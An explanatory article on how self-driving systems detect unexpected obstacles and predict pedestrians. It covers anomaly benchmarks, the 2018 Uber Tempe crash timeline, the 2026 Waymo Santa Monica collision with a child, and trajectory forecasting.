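Both benchmarks rank methods by average precision. The software sorts all pixels from most to least anomalous, then lowers the threshold for flagging them step by step. At each step, precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels flagged so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. For example, if an image has two anomalous pixels and they rank first and third, precision is 100% when the software finds the first and 67% when it finds the second,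 so the average precision is about 83%.

Random guessing scores about 14 on the anomaly track, because anomalies fill much of those images, but only 0.3 on the obstacle track. In the 2021 tests, the maximum-softmax method scored 28.0 on the anomaly track and 15.7 on the obstacle track. It therefore improved on chance more on the obstacle track, despite scoring lower there.

The second measure, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, is the share of normal pixels the software flags when its threshold is just low enough to find 95% of the anomalous pixels. The table combines two of the 2021 results from Chan and colleagues with later ones that Mu and colleagues collected.

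| Method | Anomaly track: average precision | Anomaly track: false alarms | Obstacle track: average precision | Obstacle track: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, tested in 2021 | 28.0 | 72.0% | 15.7 | 16.6% |
| Training on stand-ins, tested in 2021 | 85.5 | 15.0% | 85.1 | 0.8% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 2.0% | 93.2 | 0.20% |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.9 | 4.9% | 95.3 | 0.07% |
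| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6 | 7.7% | 94.5 | 0.05% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 | 54.3% | 88.9 | 0.30% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5% | 90.6 | 0.07% |

Methods have improved greatly, but none is best on every test. PixOOD does badly on the anomaly track, yet on the Lost & Found images in Fishyscapes it reaches an average precision of 93.6, against 77.8 for LARAD. Mu and colleagues explain that LARAD relies on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. An engineer who chose a method from one column of the table could get poor results on a different kind of object.

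Pixel scores can also hide missed objects, because one large object contains as many pixels as dozens of small ones. In the 2021 tests, the method trained on stand-ins had an average precision of 85.1 on the obstacle track. But at the threshold Chan and colleagues chose for marking whole objects, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and reported 151 false ones, even though a match required only about a quarter overlap. Mu and colleagues report only pixel measures, which do not show how many whole objects the newer methods miss.

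### What a false-alarm rate of 0.07% means on the road

An obstacle-track image has about 2.07 million pixels, and on average 39% of them show clear road. At a rate of 0.07%, the software would therefore flag about 570 pixels of empty road per image, enough to fill a square 24 pixels wide. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view, a box almost 30 centimetres across would appear that size from 20 metres away.

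The effect on the driver depends on how these pixels are spread out. Scattered single pixels would cause no trouble, because the software can discard them. But if the pixels always formed false obstacles of the average size in the benchmark, about 2,070 pixels, there would be one false obstacle in every 3.7 images. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres every five seconds. If each 70-metre stretch counts as a new image, the car would encounter a false obstacle about every 18 seconds, and a passenger would certainly notice if it braked for each one.

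Tracking objects across frames could remove some of these false alarms, but probably not those caused by a patch or shadow that looks like an object in every frame. The alarms would also be less reliable in traffic than on the benchmark. At 95% detection and a 0.07% false-alarm rate, about four in five flagged pixels belong to real obstacles, because the benchmark track has more obstacles than images. On an ordinary road, nearly all images would be free of debris, so almost every alarm would be false.

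### Do models trained on far wider data do better?

Vision-language models can improve detection. They learn from images paired with text, and these images show many more kinds of object than Cityscapes does. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes a method that raised an existing detector's average precision on Lost & Found images from 46.0 to 69.5, still well below PixOOD's score.

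A car that detects an object may still fail to avoid it, so Gerstenecker and colleagues tested complete driving models on 100 pairs of simulated routes. In each pair, one route contained a familiar situation, and the other had the same road and traffic with one change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or a fully blocked road. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones.

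SimLingo, a vision-language model with one front camera, fell from 79% success to 55% on the unfamiliar routes. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar but no language model, fell from 79% to 61%. *BLUE* (2026) presents a model built on SimLingo that raised success on these routes from 55% to 59%. Wider training data have not given these models a clear advantage in the simulator, although the models also differ in sensors and design.

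When pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases, and its language output often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually printed with a full-size photograph of a road. SimLingo steered according to the road in the photograph. TransFuser++ also failed to react to the wall, although it had lidar.

Better perception would not fix every failure. The simulator gives a planner called PlanT 2.0 the exact position of every object, yet its success rate fell from 85% to 58%. In one construction scene, it drove perfectly, but its score fell to zero when the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to go around a familiar arrangement of cones rather than whatever blocks the lane. A rule-based planner with access to the simulator's information succeeded on 95% of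 the unfamiliar routes, so they were passable. However, Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended that planner to handle these situations, so its success does not show that hand-written rules would handle situations nobody anticipated.

The evidence from real roads is more encouraging. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,000 uncommon scenes, including accidents, road closures and construction zones. They compared older driving models with reasoning models, which write out an explanation before choosing a path. The best reasoning model, Alpamayo 2, planned paths that differed from the reference path by 2.5 metres on average, compared with 10.0 metres for the best older model. Another reasoning model, AutoVLA, did worse than all three older models, with an average error of 22.1 metres.

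The reasoning models' planned paths also often differed from their written explanations. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, the explanation is that part of the lane is closed and the car should slow down and steer left, but the planned path continues straight at the same speed. All the actions in the explanation matched the planned path in only 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model, and in 14% for Alpamayo 2. When the two disagreed, the written actions were usually better than the planned path. Making the explanation nonsensical only weakly affected the path, so the models did not fully use their own correct reasoning.

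Broader training therefore seems to help models recognise some unusual scenes, but a model can recognise such a scene and still drive into the obstacle. These tests also scored planned paths on recorded scenes, and no car drove those paths. Because the training data is so broad, outsiders often cannot tell whether a scene was new to the model.

### Who chose the unknown objects?

Any benchmark of unknown objects contains only things its makers thought of. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is far too small to represent every possible anomaly, and that developers may tune their methods to it. Even the regular additions to Fishyscapes came from web searches for a list of keywords. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) adds that existing benchmarks lack varied weather and complex driving scenes.

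The objection is strongest when a familiar object does something strange. In the anomaly track, an object is unknown only if it fits none of the 19 classes. The towed pickup in Phoenix would not count as unknown, so a method could get a perfect score on that track and still be useless for predicting the pickup's path.

Because a benchmark's designers choose its objects, success on it is weaker evidence than failure. A method that misses the benchmark's tree stumps is unlikely to be reliable with objects nobody thought to include, but one that finds every stump may still miss something else. A fairer test would use objects taken from crash and debris records.

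### Detecting something solid without naming it

One reply is that a car needs only to detect that something solid is in its way, not to identify it, so it does not matter whether anyone anticipated the object.

Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, apply this idea with a single camera. They use a general segmentation model to mark the road, giving it three points near the bottom of the image as examples of road and two near the top as examples of non-road. Anything within the road area that the model does not mark as road is a possible obstacle. A second model estimates depth, and the software compares the depth of each possible obstacle with that of the ring of road around it. If the two are nearly the same, the software discards the object as a marking or manhole cover.

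The method performs well on road benchmarks without any examples of obstacles, but it depends on two learned models. It can also fail when an obstacle is very close, because one of the three lower points may fall on the obstacle, and the software then gives that point to the model as an example of road.

Lidar measures shape more directly. *Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a check on obstacle detection that is guaranteed to find objects above a minimum height, which was under half a metre at distances up to 75 metres. Its tests found no missed obstacles, but a low object such as a flat tyre tread could fall below that minimum. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported that combining geometry with learned labels found 50% more obstacles than earlier methods, with 13% fewer false alarms.

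Lidar measurements help only if the car uses them. In Fail2Drive, large obstacles were clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but its detector drew no box around them and the car often hit them. Adding lidar to a network that responds only to familiar shapes does not give the car a general ability to avoid solid objects.

Harmless objects are a harder case for geometric checks. A plastic bag blowing across the lane has height and depth, so a geometric check will flag it. Braking for it may cause a rear-end collision, and the car can drive on safely only if it identifies the object as a bag. The driving models in Fail2Drive mostly ignored harmless objects outside their path, although PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that it could have passed without swerving. A bag directly ahead is more difficult because the car cannot dismiss it based on its position.

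Steam and smoke have no fixed shape, but they reflect enough light to look solid. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a driverless shuttle that encountered steam from a heating system beside the road. Its cameras and lidar detected the steam, and the software treated it as an obstacle. The shuttle would wait for such obstacles to disappear, which is tolerable for a slow shuttle but dangerous on a freeway. Always ignoring steam and smoke would also be dangerous, because smoke can hide a stopped car.

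The same shuttle had the opposite problem with a fallen traffic cone. It detected the cone and braked in time, but then moved forward and crushed it. Apparently the cone was where the sensors could no longer detect it, and the software did not keep track of objects that had disappeared from view.

The geometric check fails differently on water, because water's surface is flat. A method that discards anything level with the road, such as a manhole cover, could also discard a flood. *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* (2021) reports that an obstacle detector for farm vehicles could not tell a puddle from a lake, and suggests adding radar, map data or virtual boundaries. Maps can show where a lake is, but not how deep the water is on a recently flooded road.

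## A woman pushing a bicycle: the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The car's radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published a timeline of what its software computed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The timeline gives the software's changing labels and predicted paths for Herzberg, but no confidence scores. Nothing comparable is public for the Tesla and Waymo cases.

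### From first detection to impact

The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. It was travelling in the right-hand of two lanes at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left towards the kerb on its right. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown.

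| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Why it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | She was walking towards the car's lane |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary | The software treated her as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The new label erased her history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Vehicles usually follow their lane, but she was crossing it |
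| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Each switch erased her history again |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | The new label erased her history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Cyclists usually ride with the traffic, but she was crossing it |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | She was still walking further into the lane |
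| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | It put her in the car's way, but too late |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By the time the software next changed her label, 0.3 seconds later, the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

Her movement was easy to predict from her positions. The lane widths in the NTSB's report imply that she walked at about 1.75 metres per second. She was about 3 metres from the median when the radar detected her. After 1.7 seconds she had walked another 3 metres and was entering the left lane, with the car still 74 metres away. The left lane is 4.1 metres wide, so at the same pace she would reach the car's lane about 2.3 seconds later, 1.6 seconds before impact. The software recorded her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

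### How doubt about the label hid her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and its goal. The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had already detected the object. The goal was an assumption about where that kind of object usually heads. For example, the software generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and disregarded it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

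Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) attributes the lack of a collision warning to this loss of path information.

The sensors kept detecting Herzberg's position while the system was unsure how to classify her. A car, a cyclist or a pedestrian following her path would have reached the same spot at the same time. But the design meant that when the system was unsure of her classification, it also failed to account for her movement, which the lidar had been recording for five seconds.

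Keeping the history might not have been enough. Herzberg walked almost 2 metres sideways while the "bicycle" label lasted, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. The timeline shows no change in the predicted path between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds, so the software apparently kept predicting that she would ride along the left lane. The assumed goal seems to have outweighed a full second of evidence that she was crossing.

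Even the correct label might not have helped, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed and direction, but only if it continuously labelled that person a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross away from a crosswalk.

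IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not label anyone outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian. A sentence in the NTSB's final report supports that reading, but the report's analysis states that the system could identify such pedestrians and only failed to assign them the goal of crossing. The analysis is more plausible, because Uber would not have needed a rule for pedestrians outside crosswalks if the software could never label them.

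### Twenty-three metres

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 23 metres from Herzberg. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At a steady deceleration $a$, a car travelling at speed $v$ stops in a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ metres}$$

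The car was therefore about 4 metres too close to stop, even if its brakes had reached that limit instantly. Uber also limited the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their limit, longer than the time left, and the car would have needed about 40 metres to stop.

The car was 107 metres from the woman when it first detected her, and it needed about 41 metres to stop. It could have stopped within its own braking limits until a little over two seconds before impact, when the software was still predicting that she would ride along the next lane.

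Braking 1.2 seconds before impact could still have made the collision less severe. If the car had reached maximum braking instantly, it would have hit Herzberg at about 16 mph instead of 39 mph. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 34 mph. Uber later raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have cut the impact speed to about 22 mph. Tempe police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, enough to stop in 21 metres if full braking were instant, which no real brakes can achieve. Slowing the car would also have given Herzberg more time to walk clear.

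### The one-second suppression of braking

Uber's software did not brake hard 1.2 seconds before impact. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator had the chance to take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

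Designers face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms when they set a detection threshold. Uber had reason to worry about sudden stops. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. But the NTSB does not attribute those 25 crashes to false alarms.

The car covered most of the remaining distance during the suppression and was about 4 metres from Herzberg when it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would avoid the collision entirely, not just to reduce the force of an impact. The car had already slowed, mostly for a planned right turn at the next intersection.

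Removing the suppression alone would probably have changed little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within its braking limits, so the software would have moved straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. That alert would have come too late for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react. At that point, the rule against braking to soften a crash therefore did more harm than the suppression.

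Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact, and in 17 simulations this slowed the car enough for her to pass safely. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

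Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results may be too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, under conditions like those in Tempe. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### The operator and the Board's probable cause

The operator was supposed to compensate for all these limits. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Records show a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

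Her lawyers gave a different account in court, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. They said she was looking at a messaging app on her work phone while the programme played on her personal one. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. Investigators estimated that such an operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time.

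The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. The other factors were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

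The Board put the software's failure to predict her path in a separate finding, not in its statement of probable cause. That finding was that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from limitations it should have anticipated. The Board reasoned that a test system will make mistakes, so its safety depends on the safeguards backing it up. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video of what they were doing. The operator in this crash had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and such repetition encourages complacency.

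The software could have alerted the operator when its label for the woman kept changing. 4brad's *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, an early commentary on the crash, suggested that a car can sound an alarm for its operator when it is uncertain about a situation. The label had changed several times by 3.8 seconds before impact. If an alarm had sounded then and the operator had taken 1.5 seconds to react, she would have braked 2.3 seconds before impact, just early enough to stop. But labels may also change often for harmless objects, which would cause false alarms.

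### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its new software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Each car again carried two operators, with a camera that sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

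The company also described a "new approach to handling uncertainty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018). The software would consider many possible outcomes, such as whether another vehicle would give way, before choosing a safe response. Such a planner could slow the car for a person who might cross, even if the system had not yet classified her.

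Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. This is weak evidence that the same would hold on faster roads, because a car at 25 mph needs only about 9 metres to stop at the old braking limit. It can wait longer than a faster car before it has to brake hard, so fewer situations become emergencies.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB's technical document, the company reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This was Uber's own test on a crash its engineers already knew in detail, so it does not show how the software would have handled another person on another road. Uber had planned some of its software changes before the crash.

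Uber sold the unit to the self-driving company Aurora in December 2020. Fortune (2020) reported that the unit had been losing roughly $500 million a year. In March 2026, Mathews (2026) reported that Uber planned to operate its own robotaxis again, using electric cars from Rivian. The NTSB had asked NHTSA to require a safety assessment from every company that tests automated cars on public roads. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives no closing date for that request.

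### Darkness, an unusual object or human behaviour?

Darkness contributed less than the video from the car suggests. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact. But the road had street lighting, and NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour found visibility much better than in the recording. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothing like Herzberg's from 194 metres away. That overstates how far an ordinary driver could have seen, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look.

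Radar and lidar do not need daylight, and both detected Herzberg from about 100 metres away. Poor camera images may still have made her harder to label, since the software combined data from all three sensors to classify objects. The lidar data were probably sparse at first, too. If a lidar's rows of beams are 0.4 degrees apart, only two or three rows will cross a standing adult at 100 metres. Yet the label changed twice more in the last 2 seconds, when she was visible to the camera and much closer to the lidar. Uber's later test is stronger evidence against darkness as the main cause, because it used data from the same dark road.

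The combination of a person and a bicycle probably explains some of the label changes. A side view of Herzberg would have shown wheels and a frame as well as legs, and none of the software's labels covered both. If Uber's training examples included few people pushing bicycles, the software's uncertainty about the label was epistemic. Uber's training data are not public, but its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and 4brad argues that a person walking a bicycle is not an unusual sight and that the cars should have encountered it often in testing.

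The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, so this was not strictly a blind spot, but the software did not respond to that uncertainty with caution. For most of the last 5 seconds, the car kept its speed while the object's label kept changing, because every path the software predicted for the object was harmless.

The crash is therefore mainly an example of failure to predict human behaviour, although Herzberg did nothing erratic. She walked at a nearly constant speed, and a forecast based on her positions would have been accurate. The software instead relied on wrong assumptions: that vehicles and cyclists would follow their lanes, that unknown objects would stay still, and that pedestrians would cross only near crosswalks. Uncertainty about her label mattered because the label determined which assumption the software applied.

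Crossing there was illegal, and signs on the median prohibited it, but people could be expected to do it anyway. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and the city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg noted in a statement attached to the agency's report that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and the company had trained them for it with motorised dummies on a closed course.

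## A child near a school in Santa Monica, and how systems predict what people will do

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from between two vehicles, away from a crosswalk. The car had only a few metres in which to brake. Elaine Herzberg was also crossing away from a crosswalk, but she was within range of the Uber car's sensors for more than five seconds. Driving software has to forecast what a visible pedestrian will do next, but when a person is hidden it has nothing to base a forecast on and must choose a speed without knowing whether anyone is there.

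### Morning drop-off on 24th Street

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which gives preliminary findings based partly on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. At about 8:30 a.m., in clear, dry daylight, the Waymo car let a passenger out in front of an elementary school. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queueing for a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth by its right rear door, went round its front and quickly crossed the street behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV.

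The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit the child with the area around its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the far kerb with minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. The car stopped almost immediately, and a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services. Police said she had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

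She came from the car's left, so she had already crossed most of its width when its right side hit her. If she had half a metre to go and was running at 3 metres per second, she needed less than 0.2 seconds more to get clear.

The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before it. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The findings do not include the car's speed inside the school zone.

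NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, instead says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's version is probably more accurate because its investigators had the video. The difference matters a little because a double-parked car outside a school is a stronger sign that a child may be getting out than a car waiting at a stop sign is. But the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at the school, so the signs were strong in either case.

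### Would a human driver have hit her harder?

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not published its own impact speed.

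Waymo's figures imply that its car began braking about 0.3 seconds earlier than the simulated human. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. At 17 mph, it covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner, and the extra braking is valuable because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

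Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects that the comparison starts too late. *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (Koopman, 2026) argues that a careful driver would have responded to the school drop-off before any child ran out. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver would have adjusted to the chaos or taken another route. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

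Koopman thinks that Waymo's claim rests on a model called NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict). Waymo's own research confirms that this model could not be used to answer his objection. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe NIEON as a tool for evaluating only the emergency response. Everything the Waymo car did beforehand, including its speed, stays the same for the simulated human. They class "managing occlusions", or allowing for things that block the view, as part of the earlier behaviour that the model leaves out. If Waymo used NIEON, its simulated human approached at 17 mph because the Waymo car did.

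The approach speed may have decided the outcome. A car that brakes at a steady rate $a$ over a distance $d$ has an impact speed given by

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

where $v_0$ is its speed before braking. The same braking over the same distance therefore always takes the same amount off the square of the speed. For the Waymo car that amount was 17² − 6², or 253 in units of mph squared, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the car would have stopped before reaching her. For the simulated human the amount is 17² − 14², or 93, so a person who had slowed to 9 mph would also have stopped in time, despite reacting later. These results depend on Waymo's rounded figures and assume that the girl appeared at the same distance.

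Many drivers would not have slowed, though. A driver going 25 mph, which was legal there, would have hit her at 19 mph even if they had braked at the same point as the Waymo car. The Waymo car probably did better than a typical driver at the speed limit and worse than a careful one. Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes does not settle which comparison is fair, because it is low relative to the average driver's rate.

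Video of the crash and a newer driver model could provide better evidence. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a model called ReD, for Reference Driver, which can simulate a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Waymo's announcement does not apply the model to the Santa Monica crash. The model's code is available for research, but outsiders would also need the crash data to apply it themselves. Waymo also has an interest in the benchmark's results. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the research behind ReD, discloses that four of its authors worked for Waymo and that the company funded part of the work at Delft University of Technology.

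### The federal investigations in December 2026

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 3,067 cars on 28 January 2026. Its main question is whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Investigators also planned to examine how Waymo's cars should behave around schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

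The public copy of Waymo's reply includes NHTSA's questions but leaves the answers blank. The agency asked how Waymo maps school zones, how often each car had driven through one, and how the software detects children and groups of children. It also asked for video of each incident overlaid with the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users. The video from 24th Street would show what the software predicted people would do, and whether it had planned to slow down before the girl appeared.

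NHTSA's eight-month target for a preliminary evaluation passed in late September. On 9 November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but reported no outcome. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB had announced a conclusion by early December.

### Why slowing down is the only answer to a hidden child

The Waymo car had lidar and radar as well as cameras, but a large SUV blocks all three. Until the girl emerged, the sensors had recorded nothing of her that a network could classify.

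The table shows how far a car travels before it stops if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The second column is for a hypothetical system that recognises a child and brakes fully the instant she appears. The third includes a half-second delay, which is plausible for software and brakes, and the fourth includes a 1.5-second delay for a human driver. The last column shows what happens if a child appears 8 metres ahead and the car takes half a second to respond.

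| Speed | No delay | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds | Child 8 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.4 m | 3.7 m | 8.1 m | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | 3.2 m | 6.6 m | 13.3 m | Stops in time |
| 20 mph | 5.7 m | 10.2 m | 19.1 m | Hits her at 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 8.9 m | 14.5 m | 25.7 m | Hits her at 21 mph |

At 25 mph, even the imaginary system needs 8.9 metres to stop, so it hits the child. A better classifier cannot prevent that collision, but slowing to 15 mph beforehand does, even with an ordinary reaction delay.

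The uncertainty about whether a child is standing behind a particular SUV is aleatoric, but training data can teach a system where hidden children are likely, such as beside a line of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning. The system needs that knowledge because it cannot slow down everywhere. Driving at 10 mph instead of 17 mph adds about nine seconds on a 100-metre street, which is a small delay to accept near a school, but almost eight minutes on a five-kilometre trip past parked cars.

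### How a system forecasts a visible person's path

Once a person is in view, trajectory prediction can begin. The Waymo research system in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) starts with the last five seconds of the scene. For each road user, the network receives the position, heading, speed and size of a box drawn around it. It also receives the road layout as a set of short lines, and the recent state of the traffic lights. A pedestrian is therefore represented as a small moving box, and the input does not include where the person is looking or whether a parent is holding their hand.

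The network then forecasts the next 11 seconds in steps of half a second. At each step it has a fixed menu of small movements, and it assigns a probability to each movement for each of eight road users. The software draws one movement per road user according to those probabilities, adds the results to the scene and repeats the process. Language models write text in much the same way, one piece at a time. The probability of a complete future is the product of the probabilities of all the moves in it:

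$$p(\text{future} \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(a_t^m \mid \text{all earlier moves}, S)$$

Here $S$ is the scene so far, $a_t^m$ is the move of road user $m$ at step $t$, $M$ is 8 and $T$ is 22. Since each move depends on everyone's earlier moves, a forecast can show a pedestrian stepping out and a driver braking half a second later in response.

One pass through these steps gives one possible future. Baniodeh and colleagues run the process 64 times, group the results into 12 typical paths for each road user, and give each path a probability. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb in 48 of the 64 runs, waiting gets a probability of about 75%.

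A planner can then test each path the car might take against each forecast and weight the harm of a collision by its probability. As with the floodwater, a small chance of serious harm can rule out a path.

Baniodeh and colleagues used a simpler method for their driving tests. Their network generated 128 possible paths for the car, and the software chose the one closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for progress along the route. The car followed that path for a tenth of a second, then the software repeated the process. This method copies what most drivers would do and has no separate term for harm. If the car drove past a pedestrian in 120 of the paths and braked in eight, the software would choose one of the 120. Waymo's commercial cars have a separate layer that checks each planned trajectory, so they don't necessarily share this weakness.

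### The pedestrian who will either cross or wait

Forecasting several paths matters because their average may match none of them. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb beside a lane 3.5 metres wide and is equally likely to cross or wait. After 2.5 seconds, she will either have reached the far side of the lane, walking at 1.4 metres per second, or still be at the kerb. The average of these two positions is the middle of the lane, 1.75 metres from the kerb, where she would not be in either case.

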